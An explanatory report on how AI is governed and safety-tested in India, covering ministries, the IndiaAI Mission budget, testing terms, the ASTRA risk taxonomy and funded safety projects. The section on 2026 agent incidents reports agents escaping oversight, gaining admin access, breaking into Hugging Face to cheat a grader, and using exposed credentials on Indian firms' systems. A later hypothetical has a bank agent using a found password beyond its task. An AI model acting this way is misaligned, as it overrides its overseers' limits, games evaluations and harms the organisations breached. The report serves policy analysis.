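# AI safety testing in India: public bodies, standards and foreign AI labs

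## How AI is governed and tested in India: the bodies and the basic terms

AI safety testing means examining an AI system for ways it could cause harm, before or during its use. In India, ministries, standards bodies, university groups and regulators do this work, and several of them had other jobs long before AI came along. India has no statute specifically on AI, and *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS, finds that no single authority is responsible for regulating it.

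India mostly uses AI models built by foreign companies. S. Krishnan is the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy. In his foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, he raised the concern that computing power, data and models are held by "a few global players". In response, the government is funding Indian models and encouraging Indian firms and public offices to use AI in farming, health and public services. The Press Information Bureau's official explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes this encouragement of AI use as a "deployment-first philosophy".

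A foreign lab (a company outside India that develops general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft) trains the model, and an Indian bank or state government builds a service on it. The Indian organisation can test its own service as much as it likes, but what it learns about the underlying model depends on what the lab lets it see.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The government's main instrument is the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Financial Outlay to Benefit Kerala with its Immense Potential* (2024). Its budget is 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion; a crore is ten million). A division of Digital India Corporation, a company under MeitY, runs the mission.

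A written reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, gives the budget split. Computing capacity gets 4,563.36 crore, or 44 per cent. The Safe and Trusted AI strand gets 20.46 crore, which is about 0.2 per cent of the total and a fifth of the amount for overheads and contingencies. The comparison is a little unfair because other strands pay for the chips and datasets that testers also need, but it gives a sense of the planners' initial priorities. The strand covers thirteen research projects and the IndiaAI Safety Institute, the national body for safety research and testing. A government statement in Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission*, from some time after April 2026, still describes the institute as "being established".

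Work on Indian models has produced more results. By August 2026 the government had picked 20 proposals for foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt. Twelve are multimodal (they handle images or sound as well as text) and eight are small language models. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists two models from the start-up Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and a set of multilingual models from BharatGen among those already released. The applicants keep the intellectual property, so public funding does not by itself give public testers access to a model.

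According to the same ministerial reply, 237 projects share 9.3 million hours of subsidised computing on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The Mission's pool holds about 38,000 of these chips, and running all of them for roughly ten days would use up the whole allowance.

### The Governance Guidelines of November 2025

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025, are the closest thing India has to a national policy on AI risk. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, drafted the text after an earlier version received more than 2,500 comments.

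The committee started from seven principles, or sutras, which it adapted from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. They are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of these could appear in any country's AI policy, but innovation over restraint is a distinct policy choice that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

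The Guidelines create no new legal duties. The committee held that existing law on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already covers many of the harms, and that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It wanted each sector's regulator to govern the uses of AI, and the state not to regulate the underlying technology. It asked companies to obey existing law and, voluntarily, to adopt codes and standards, open a complaints channel, and publish reports on the risk of harm in Indian conditions. It asked regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they find them necessary. It also favoured what Indian officials call a techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into the design of a system so that, for example, personal data moves only with a digital token of the owner's consent. Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based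 AI Governance Framework* reports a junior minister's confirmation that the Guidelines introduce no statutory independent audits and no appeal system.

To get companies to comply, the committee relies on reputation, peer pressure and incentives such as a place in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with some legal immunity. It adds that some voluntary measures may become compulsory as the industry matures. Sinha, in *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing*, pointed out that nobody yet knew what form the industry codes would take, and thought that the text achieved little beyond giving the government a framework to show at its AI summit in February 2026. The government partly agrees, since the Press Information Bureau explainer lists the lack of legal enforceability among the open problems. Sinha's verdict does understate the role of the sector regulators, which already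 have real powers over banks, insurers and telephone companies, but a foreign lab is none of these. This may change, since Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that a new government group would press for a single legal framework covering developers of large language models.

### Who does what

That group came out of the Guidelines, in which the committee proposed a small AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise it, and a properly funded safety institute to test systems and draft standards. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* records that MeitY announced the coordinating body on 13 April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) followed within the week. Its task is to turn technical and policy questions into advice that the group can use, according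 to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

The group differs from the one the committee proposed, which would have had the government's principal scientific adviser as chair and seats for the RBI, the securities and telecom regulators and the competition commission, among others. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists the members named in the official notification. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is the chair, the scientific adviser is an ordinary member, and no sector regulator has a seat. The regulators' absence is odd because the plan leaves enforcement to them, though the group can presumably consult them.

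The chief economic adviser and the secretary for economic affairs are new on the list, and several of the group's tasks are economic. The group is to study the emerging risks of AI, forecast its effect on jobs, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The criteria for sorting are the state of the data, skills, legal frameworks and the labour market's capacity to adjust, and do not include test results.

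Around the two new bodies stand older ones, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Body | Part in governing or testing AI | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|
| MeitY | Lead ministry for AI policy | Yes, under existing information technology law |
| IndiaAI Mission | Funds computing, data, models and safety research | No |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Research, testing, draft standards, advice | The Guidelines propose no such power |
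| AIGEG | Coordinates ministries and regulators | Its terms of reference provide for guidelines, not orders |
| TPEC | Advises AIGEG | No |
| CERT-In, the national agency for computer security incidents | Advisories on AI threats; incident reports | Yes, on security matters |
| Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) and Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) | Standards on AI terms, risk, fairness and testing | Not through the standards alone, which the Guidelines class as voluntary |
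| Sector regulators: RBI (banking), SEBI (securities), IRDAI (insurance), TRAI (telecom) | Rules and supervision for AI in their own sectors | Yes, within their legal mandates |

CERT-In has some of the firmest rules of these bodies. Its 2022 directions require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours, keep logs for 180 days and make audits possible. Ravindran's committee interprets them as covering AI systems in cloud platforms, financial technology and critical infrastructure. However, an AI system can give seriously harmful advice without any security incident that would have to be reported.

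### The testing terms, worked through one chatbot

In an invented example, a lender in Uttar Pradesh offers its customers a chatbot that gives loan advice in Hindi. The lender built it on a foreign lab's model, adding written instructions and a list of its own loan products. A farmer who wants to borrow 50,000 rupees and repay it in twelve equal monthly instalments asks whether a loan at 12 per cent "flat" or one at 18 per cent on the reducing balance is cheaper. The chatbot picks the 12 per cent loan.

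That is wrong. A flat rate charges interest on the full 50,000 rupees for the whole year, even though the farmer repays the loan monthly, so the interest is 6,000 rupees. The interest on the other loan is about 5,000. The "12 per cent" loan costs about 21.5 per cent a year when its rate is calculated on the reducing balance, as the other loan's is.

The farmer has some protection. According to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the Consumer Protection Act of 2019 can apply where an AI system mis-sells a financial product, and the RBI's digital lending rules of 2022 require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions. It is debatable whether a chatbot that only gives advice is making a decision. Either way, someone has to find the error first, which is the purpose of *evaluation*, a general term for any planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves.

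A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For the lender's chatbot, it might be 500 questions about loans, in Hindi, with agreed answers. If the chatbot gets 460 right, or 92 per cent, and a version on a rival model gets 85 per cent, the lender has a reason to prefer the first. But unless someone reads the 40 wrong answers, the lender does not know whether they are spread across many topics or all concern flat rates. If the questions are single sentences in textbook Hindi, the score does not show how well the chatbot handles people who type Hindi in Roman letters, or who reach their main question only in their ninth message. And if the testers put the questions to the bare model, without the lender's instructions and product list, they have scored a different system from the one the farmer used.

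In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. A tester might pose as a borrower's brother to get at her loan file, hide an instruction in an uploaded salary slip, or keep pleading until the chatbot promises a loan that the lender would refuse. A good team finds failures that nobody had thought to include in a question set, but it cannot measure how often ordinary customers would run into them. If the team finds no failures in a week, the system may be sound or the testers may be weak. The team could also miss the flat-rate error, because the chatbot can make it without being attacked. The glossary of the Guidelines defines red teaming more narrowly, as a simulated attack to assess an organisation's security, which would hardly cover pleading for a loan.

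A *standard* is a published specification of requirements or test methods that a recognised body has agreed on. Two laboratories that test a system to the same standard should measure the same thing in the same way. TEC's voluntary standard on fairness, for instance, covers the detection of bias, and a tester could use a method of that kind to check whether the chatbot gives the same advice to women and men with the same income. Other standards cover how an organisation manages its systems, such as whether the lender has made someone responsible for the chatbot and keeps a record of its risks. A lender can meet a standard of this second kind even if its chatbot still gets interest rates wrong.

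*Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or an organisation meets a standard. It spares the farmer from reading a test report. But it covers only what the certifier examined, so if the foreign lab replaces the chatbot's model in March, a certificate from January does not apply to the new one. The committee uses the term loosely. It refers to "self-certifications", and in its annexe on voluntary measures it includes certification marks based on self-assessment as well as outside review. A mark based on the company's own check is much weaker evidence than one based on an outsider's.

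An *audit* is an examination of a particular system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in findings. Of all these methods, it can come closest to the farmer's actual conversation. An auditor could draw a thousand chats from the lender's records, check them against the lending rules, ask who approved the product list and find out what became of complaints. If the criteria require the chatbot to compare loans on a common annual rate, the audit should reveal the error, though only months later and after many loans have been made. If they cover only consent and data security, the auditor may read the conversation in which the chatbot misled the farmer and still find no fault. An auditor hired by the lender can see only what the lender sees, which is the questions put to the model and its answers. The auditor would need the lab's help to learn why the model confuses the two rates and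 what the lab will change in the next version.

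## Which risks the testing is meant to find

In the everyday sense, AI safety includes preventing a chatbot from telling a farmer the wrong cost of a loan. The term can also mean keeping hackers out of the chatbot, or finding out whether the underlying model could break into a bank by itself. Each of these needs different tests and testers, so a budget for "AI safety" is hard to interpret without knowing which of them it funds.

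### Three meanings of AI safety

Harms from systems in use include biased decisions, wrong advice and fakes. A lender's model may turn people down because of their caste, religion or sex, and a voice tutor may misunderstand a child who speaks a tribal language. Deepfakes (realistic faked images, video or voices) get a lot of attention from ministers. Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" when he announced plans for AI rules on 8 October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Testers look for these harms by giving the finished system realistic cases and comparing how it treats different people.

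CERT-In deals with security risks. An attacker may corrupt a model's training data, trick the model into revealing customer records, or use it to break into connected systems. Testers look for these weaknesses by acting as attackers. CERT-In's May blueprint on defending against AI-assisted attacks has a chapter on adopting AI securely (CERT-In, 2026).

AI safety can also cover the dangerous abilities or uncontrolled behaviour of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Such a model may find unknown flaws in software, help a novice develop a biological weapon, or pursue a task in ways that nobody authorised. To measure what it can do, testers usually have to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. If the model is closed, they need the lab's help to do this.

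Internationally, "AI safety" increasingly refers to risks from frontier models, while in India it increasingly refers to harm from AI in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 30 countries and international bodies helped to review, narrowed its scope to frontier risks and dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. In his foreword to the report, Vaishnaw tied safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar change in the focus of the global AI summits, from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to real-world impact in New Delhi in February 2026.

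### How ASTRA classifies the risks

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), also published in February, classifies AI risks for India. The team, mostly from Ashoka University, was thinking mainly of the country's digital public goods, which are shared public systems such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) for instant payments.

Under one definition, an AI safety risk is a hazard that comes from a flaw in a system's design and makes the system depart from its intended function. The definition comes with a short cut for laypeople, under which a risk counts if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Biased lending caused by skewed data therefore counts, and so does a malicious user's deepfake, because the system lacked guardrails. The destruction of a data centre does not count, and neither do autonomous weapons used as intended. The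 short cut and the definition give different answers about these weapons, because a new version could conceivably refuse to fire.

The team worked from cases up to categories, an approach known as grounded theory. It had seven steps:

1. Collect research and news reports about AI risks, especially in India.
2. Pick the fields in which risks came up often. These were lending, education, law, agriculture and health.
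3. List the documented cases in each field.
4. Decide, over several rounds of discussion, which cases count as safety risks.
5. Group those cases into narrow classes, and the classes into broad categories.
6. Work out when each risk arises (development, deployment or use), whether the system or a user causes it, and whether anyone intends it.
7. Merge the lists for the separate fields into one.

This version covers only lending and education in detail. The merged list has 37 classes, in these categories:

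| Category | What goes wrong | An example from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and exclusion | Unequal treatment by caste, religion, gender, language, disability or place | A credit model marks down women with thin credit files and shared accounts |
| Toxicity | Hate speech, explicit images, manipulation | A chatbot trained to maximise repayments sends borrowers threats |
| Hallucination and error | False or outdated statements, wrong sums | A bank's chatbot invents loan terms |
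| Situational awareness | The system assumes connections or devices that users lack | A learning app will not install on a state's old tablets |
| Security and privacy | Corrupted data, tricked models, leaks, intrusive guesses | A lender's system infers a pregnancy from spending and raises the risk score |
| Human-computer interaction | People rely on the system too much | Lawyers lose the habit of legal reasoning |
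| Socioeconomic and environmental | Concentrated power, lost jobs, energy use | A few companies control most advanced computing |
| Dangerous capabilities | The model can do something that helps people cause serious harm | A model gives instructions for harmful biological compounds |
| Uninterpretability | Nobody can explain a decision | A job applicant is rejected on an unexplained score |

A tester can turn many of these entries into test questions. One entry, about finance chatbots that give wrong interest rates or instalments, describes the flat-rate error almost exactly. The classification also includes details that a foreign checklist would probably omit. For example, many Indians use initials to hide a surname that would reveal their caste, so a name can be sensitive in a way that Western privacy rules do not account for.

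The list is less useful for deciding what to test first. Aggarwal and colleagues treat risk as likelihood times severity, but they concede that the likelihood is often impossible to estimate for AI, and they give no frequencies. They write that each class corresponds to a concrete event, yet some entries read like imagined scenarios, such as one in which a fraud ring discovers that a lender's model rates applicants with a premium email address as more trustworthy. The table also includes job losses, although they had ruled labour disruption out of scope. Nine classes in the published table concern false or misleading output, six concern bias and one concerns dangerous capabilities.

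### The agent incidents of 2026

That imbalance is deliberate. The paper leaves out superintelligent systems that escape human oversight and other catastrophic risks as "speculative in India's current deployment landscape". Within months, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out long tasks with software tools) that were not superintelligent were escaping oversight, getting out of test environments and into other people's computers.

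The best-known case began at OpenAI. According to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), copies of an unreleased model that were being trained to work together found that they could leave one another notes on an internal server. They had internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and staff noticed only when the agents crashed the server. Later, OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work on nearly 900 security puzzles. Over around five days, some 700 of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research, to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could cheat it better. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what had happened.

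Mithun MK (2026) recounts in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one run in 47,000. If every run carried the same risk, a tester who watched a thousand runs would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing a break-in.

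CERT-In made India's own cases public on 15 October, in an entry in its *Advisories*. Several model providers had told the agency that their agents, during research and evaluation, had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. The agents used credentials that the organisations had left exposed in application settings, public code repositories and overly broad cloud permissions, and none of the organisations noticed. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) described this as the country's first official account of such breaches. It also said that CERT-In named neither the providers nor the victims, so it is unclear whether these cases are connected with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

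The same CERT-In advisory described ordinary criminals who had used freely available agent tools to break into Indian systems for money. The tools cut the time from first entry to final damage from days to a few hours, and victims who cleaned up badly were attacked again within days. The agents did what the criminals wanted, so these cases did not involve a loss of control over a model.

### Should India test for harms in use first?

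Several Indian writers and analysts hold that everyday harms deserve priority. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. India deploys far more AI than it trains, so most of the harm to Indians will come from how people use AI in India.
2. Foreign tests leave out India's social divisions, so Indian testers must cover them or nobody will.
3. India has few testers and little money for them, so they should work where they add most.
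4. Therefore they should test first for harms in use.

The facts behind the first premise are solid. Menon (2026), in *The AI Scale Trap Facing Indian CIOs and CTOs*, reported that about 59 per cent of large Indian enterprises had deployed AI, the highest share in the world. The Week's *India needs more than a summit to open the doors* (2026) says India has the most ChatGPT users, and Open Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that most use of general-purpose language models in India runs through foreign platforms. Analysts cited in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) concluded that adoption and its consequences are India's more immediate concern.

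But even if India mostly deploys AI, there is less reason since October to expect the harm to come mostly from deployment. Nothing in CERT-In's account suggests that the victims had to be using AI. They were vulnerable because they had systems on the internet and had left credentials unsecured. A country can therefore face risks from frontier models even if it neither trains nor buys them.

CERT-In called the underlying weaknesses conventional, and an organisation that removes a password from a public repository stops both AI agents and human thieves. The Indian cases are therefore a better argument for ordinary security work and intrusion detection than for a laboratory in Delhi that measures what frontier models can do.

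Aggarwal and colleagues point out that Western risk lists omit caste, and that even a benchmark built from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies does not cover India's languages and uneven institutions. After Donald Trump and leading technology firms signed a voluntary safety pact on 29 September, Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reported that industry experts wanted a framework suited to India's languages and scale.

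The premise matters only if somebody abroad is already dealing with the frontier risks, and the Hugging Face case casts doubt on that because the evaluation itself caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues had already warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. India has good reason to distrust the foreign results, but Indian testers would not necessarily have done better, because the model was unreleased and they had no access to it. Early notice from the lab and a right to ask questions would have helped India.

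The IndiaAI Mission's safety budget is also small. A serious programme of frontier evaluations could use it up without finding anything that the labs and the larger foreign institutes had missed. A few hundred well-made questions in Bhojpuri about loans would cost much less, and a lender could act on the results. So the case for putting local harms first mostly holds for tests of models, but it should not be extended to all safety spending. Nobody knows how often biased lending and break-ins each happen, so nobody can show that biased lending does more damage, and a small team that follows frontier incidents and knows whom to call at each lab would not cost much.

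### Why the government will not slow down

In September, as the heads of several leading labs called for slower development, ministry sources said India should carry on because it concentrates on applications and a duty to report safety incidents already exists, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) said India has a different task from the labs: building computing capacity, models and safeguards. In November, Vaishnaw repeated the aim of making India the world's AI application capital, according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026).

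The point about applications is fair. The disclosed agent breaches happened during model providers' research and evaluation, so a slower rollout of farming or health services would not have prevented them. However, the six-hour reporting duty is a poor defence, because an organisation cannot report a break-in it never notices. CERT-In also describes the providers' disclosures as voluntary, which suggests that it does not think its reporting rules bind the providers in such cases.

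Other writers think the government underrates what frontier models could do to Indian institutions. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) reported that CERT-In itself warned in April that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find software flaws and develop attacks on their own. In Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), Lalitagauri Kulkarni noted that the RBI's *Financial Stability Report* had identified AI as a new form of operational risk, and worried about UPI, telecom networks and health care. She wants India to be able to judge for itself when a model is safe enough for Indian conditions. She is also concerned about dependence, since US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models in June. An Indian bank that relied on such a model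 could lose access overnight, even if the model had passed every test.

Ravindran and Joshi argue for independent checks, tiered access to powerful models and compulsory incident reports, although Ravindran chaired the committee behind the Governance Guidelines, which relied mainly on voluntary measures. Mithun MK wants India to back a temporary, verifiable pause in frontier AI development. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argued that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence".

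The ministry may be moving toward their position. Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper on AI rules within a month of 8 October. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

### A hard case: an agent inside a bank

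People who disagree about priorities assume that testers can tell the three kinds of risk apart. Suppose a bank tells an agent built on a foreign lab's model to clear, by evening, 60 loan applications that lack proof of income. The agent is supposed to write to the applicants. Instead, it finds a password in a shared settings file, opens the account database without authorisation, and estimates each applicant's income from a year of transactions. It approves 36 of the 40 applicants who receive a monthly salary, but only 5 of the other 20, who sell crops twice a year or share an account with a husband.

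After one afternoon's work, the bank has a biased lending process, a security breach and an agent that exceeded its instructions. A fairness test on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex could find no bias, because the income is already filled in. A security tester might find the password, but the bank's intrusion alarms could fail to go off because the agent is a legitimate user of the network. The lab's own tests might show that the model sometimes uses passwords it finds, but they could not show that this bank leaves them in shared files.

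ASTRA has risk classes for the gender bias, the bias against irregular incomes and perhaps the loss of privacy. It has none for an agent that goes beyond its task, because its security classes mostly cover attacks on AI systems or leaks from them. A tester who followed the list would probably report the biased lending and recommend better training data, but miss the agent's use of the password.

To catch all of it, the bank would have to run the whole agent in a copy of its systems, with invented customers and a few planted passwords. It would also have to record every file the agent opens and compare approvals across groups. The copy would need to be isolated from the live database and the internet, and OpenAI's arrangements failed to provide that isolation. The RBI, as the banks' supervisor, is the most likely body to ask for such a test, but it would need CERT-In's knowledge of break-ins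 and the lab's knowledge of the model to design a good one.

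## The IndiaAI Safety Institute and what a safety institute needs

A single bank has little reason to pay for a full test of its agent in a copy of its systems, let alone to repeat the test whenever the model changes, and the RBI's supervisors are experts on banks. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes for such work. By the definition in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), these are organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. Such a body needs at least six things:

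1. A mandate, meaning a written statement of what it may test and who has to act on its findings.
2. Permanent technical staff. Testers need months to learn how a family of models behaves, and a lab will want to know who is handling its secrets.
3. Money that arrives every year, because a lab may replace in September the model that passed in March.
4. Computing power to run models, and to run the mock banks or hospitals around them.
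5. Evaluator access, which is permission and the technical means to test the model itself, possibly before release or without its safeguards. With ordinary user access, a tester can do only what any customer can do.
6. Published results, in enough detail for a lender to use them and for another laboratory to check them.

Whether the IndiaAI Safety Institute has these things depends partly on whether it exists, and official accounts conflict on that.

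### Announced, "established", not yet constituted

Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025. In its release, the Press Information Bureau (2025) wrote that India "is establishing" it, and IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), published the next day, also described the institute as planned. The IndiaAI Mission would incubate it on a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office coordinates work done at universities, companies and other partners. Its research would use Indian datasets and suit the country's society and languages.

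Within months, sources were describing the institute as already established. According to Lokmat Times, a minister said in a written reply that India "has established" it to coordinate efforts on responsible AI. This was probably Vaishnaw's answer of 30 July 2025 in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. LatestLY's *India to Host AI Impact Summit in February 2026* also covers that answer. In March 2026 a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described the institute as already operating. *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary of a government release of 27 July by the exam-preparation site Ease My Prep, describes it as "set up". A newspaper report from September, *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* (Shinde, 2026), also treats it as established.

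These accounts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The magazine counted eight funded projects five months after the government had raised the number to thirteen. The July summary described the Governance Guidelines as still being developed more than eight months after MeitY had released them. Both seem to contain reused old text.

Other evidence suggests that the institute had not yet been formally established. The government statement in Vikaspedia, from some time after April 2026, still described it as "being established". On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said that the Mission intended to add safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution". That wording is a paraphrase in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), so he may have put it more loosely. But he was well placed to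 know, since the Mission is incubating the institute.

The accounts are consistent if the institute exists as a programme but not yet as an organisation. Under the January 2025 design, universities and companies join the hub by taking up projects in the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI strand. Those projects are in place, so an official can say in good faith that India has established the institute. Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council before the February 2026 summit, called the model "virtual", with separate cells for separate mandates. (She dated the launch to March 2024, when the Cabinet approved the Mission as a whole.) Formally constituting the institute would presumably require an order or a registration that gives it a legal form, a governing body and posts to fill.

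The choice of legal form will affect how freely the institute can report poor test results. Shrivastava is also a joint secretary in MeitY, and the Mission that incubates the institute pays for the Indian foundation models the institute should test. If a flagship model failed, testers inside that structure would have to report the failure to the body that funds them. A fixed term for the director and a right to publish without the ministry's approval would help, and the government can still write both into the founding document.

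### Adviser or regulator

In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether it had settled how to choose the members. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, gave a single reply that answered no part of the question. The reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), cites India's international rankings in AI skills and lists 27 planned data laboratories. It mentions the institute only at the end, where it says that the government had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies on its scope and operational model. The institute's announcement was still six weeks away, and the government may not yet have decided.

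The Governance Guidelines of November 2025 proposed no power for the institute to compel anyone, which makes it an adviser. That role is set out only in a policy document, which a ministry can revise without Parliament's approval.

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, a testing specialist and chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Shinde that high-risk and frontier AI needs an independent regulator with the power to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. He argues that a body without such authority ends up as a coordination forum. He was speaking of industry bodies, but the same applies to a public institute that a lab can turn down. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep the rules voluntary for models and make them binding where companies deploy AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He thinks India needs the ability to test systems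 independently before it needs more principles.

An institute that only advises has an advantage, because a lab may show it a rough, unreleased model that the lab would hide from a regulator with the power to fine it. The institute can then help fix the model. India could also divide the work, with the institute running the tests and the RBI or CERT-In using existing powers to act on the results. That would work for the bank in the example, but it would do much less about the lab that made the model, which no sector regulator supervises.

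### Staff, money, computing power and access

Ravindran, whose committee designed the governance system, wrote with Joshi in September 2026 that its architecture is thoughtful but that India still needs "experts whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". University researchers can do this work very well, but they also teach, and their doctoral students leave when they graduate.

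The budget would not pay for many full-time testers. The Cabinet fixed it ten months before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so the planners probably did not budget for a permanent body. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, includes a table from the ministry in which the figure for Safe and Trusted AI is still 20.46 crore rupees over five years. The ministry told the committee that this strand pays for projects, tools, self-assessment checklists and guidelines.

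Spread evenly over five years, the money comes to about 4.1 crore rupees a year. Good engineers might cost 40 lakh rupees a year each (a lakh is 100,000), though this is a guess. At that rate, twenty testers would cost 8 crore a year, or 40 crore over five years, which is about twice the strand's whole budget. That budget also has to fund thirteen research projects, so a serious institute needs money from elsewhere in the Mission or a new grant.

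Computing power should be much easier to find. The larger of Sarvam AI's two models has 105 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 210 gigabytes, so the model would fit on about four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, with some memory left for running it. The Mission's pool has about 38,000 chips. Large experiments with many agents need far more than four, but the institute should have enough if it can draw on the pool. Closed foreign models run on servers that the lab or its cloud partner controls, so Indian chips would run only the mock bank around them.

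So access is the harder problem. The government can require access as a condition of funding Indian models, and testers can download any model whose developer has released its parameters. For a closed foreign model, the institute needs the developer's consent, which is easier to get with trained staff, a secure laboratory and someone authorized to sign a confidentiality agreement.

### The thirteen projects

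The Mission chose its safety projects in two rounds. The ministry's reply of December 2024 lists the first eight. The Mission selected the other five from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). In the table, IIT stands for Indian Institute of Technology, IIIT for Indian Institute of Information Technology, and TEC for the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre. The purposes are based on the official titles and themes, and the sorting in the last column is an interpretation.

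| Institutions | Purpose | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| IIT Jodhpur | Make generative models forget unwanted training data | Improves models |
| IIT Roorkee | Generate artificial data to correct biased datasets | Improves models |
| National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reduce bias in health-care AI | Improves models |
| Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Pune; Mindgraph Technology | Make AI for security explainable and protective of privacy | Improves models |
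| IIT Delhi; IIIT Delhi; IIT Dharwad; TEC | Train models without exposing private data | Improves models |
| IIIT Delhi; TEC | Assess the fairness of a model | Tests AI systems |
| Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for participatory audits of algorithms | Tests AI systems |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham; TEC | Track-LLM, a framework for testing the transparency and risks of language models | Tests AI systems |
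| IIT Jodhpur; IIT Madras | Saakshya, a deepfake detector made of several cooperating agents | Detects fakes |
| IIT Mandi; Directorate of Forensic Services, Himachal Pradesh | AI Vishleshak, which detects faked audio and video and forged signatures | Detects fakes |
| IIT Kharagpur | Detect faked voices in real time | Detects fakes |
| Digital Futures Lab; Karya | Measure gender bias in language models for agriculture | Tests AI systems |
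| Globals ITES; IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, a tool that attacks generative AI systems to find weaknesses | Tests AI systems |

Five of the thirteen projects build ways to test an AI system, five develop methods for making better models, and three detect fakes. All of this can be useful, but it is an odd core for a testing institute, since eight of the projects do something other than testing. Their titles suggest that none of them measures whether a model can help to build a weapon or escape its test environment. Anvil is the closest, since a penetration tester also looks for ways through a barrier, though from the attacker's side.

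The selection also covers fewer topics than the Mission asked for. Its second call invited proposals on watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. Three of the five winners are deepfake detectors, and none of the five falls under watermarking, ethical frameworks or risk assessment. The selectors may have found the deepfake proposals better, or may have shared the ministers' interest in deepfakes.

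Neither official list gives budgets, deadlines or findings, so a lender could not use them to choose a tool. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained to Business Standard that India had yet to produce a single AI safety benchmark. TEC's involvement in three of the projects is promising because TEC also writes standards, and a method that works in a project could become part of a standard.

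### How unlearning and federated training work

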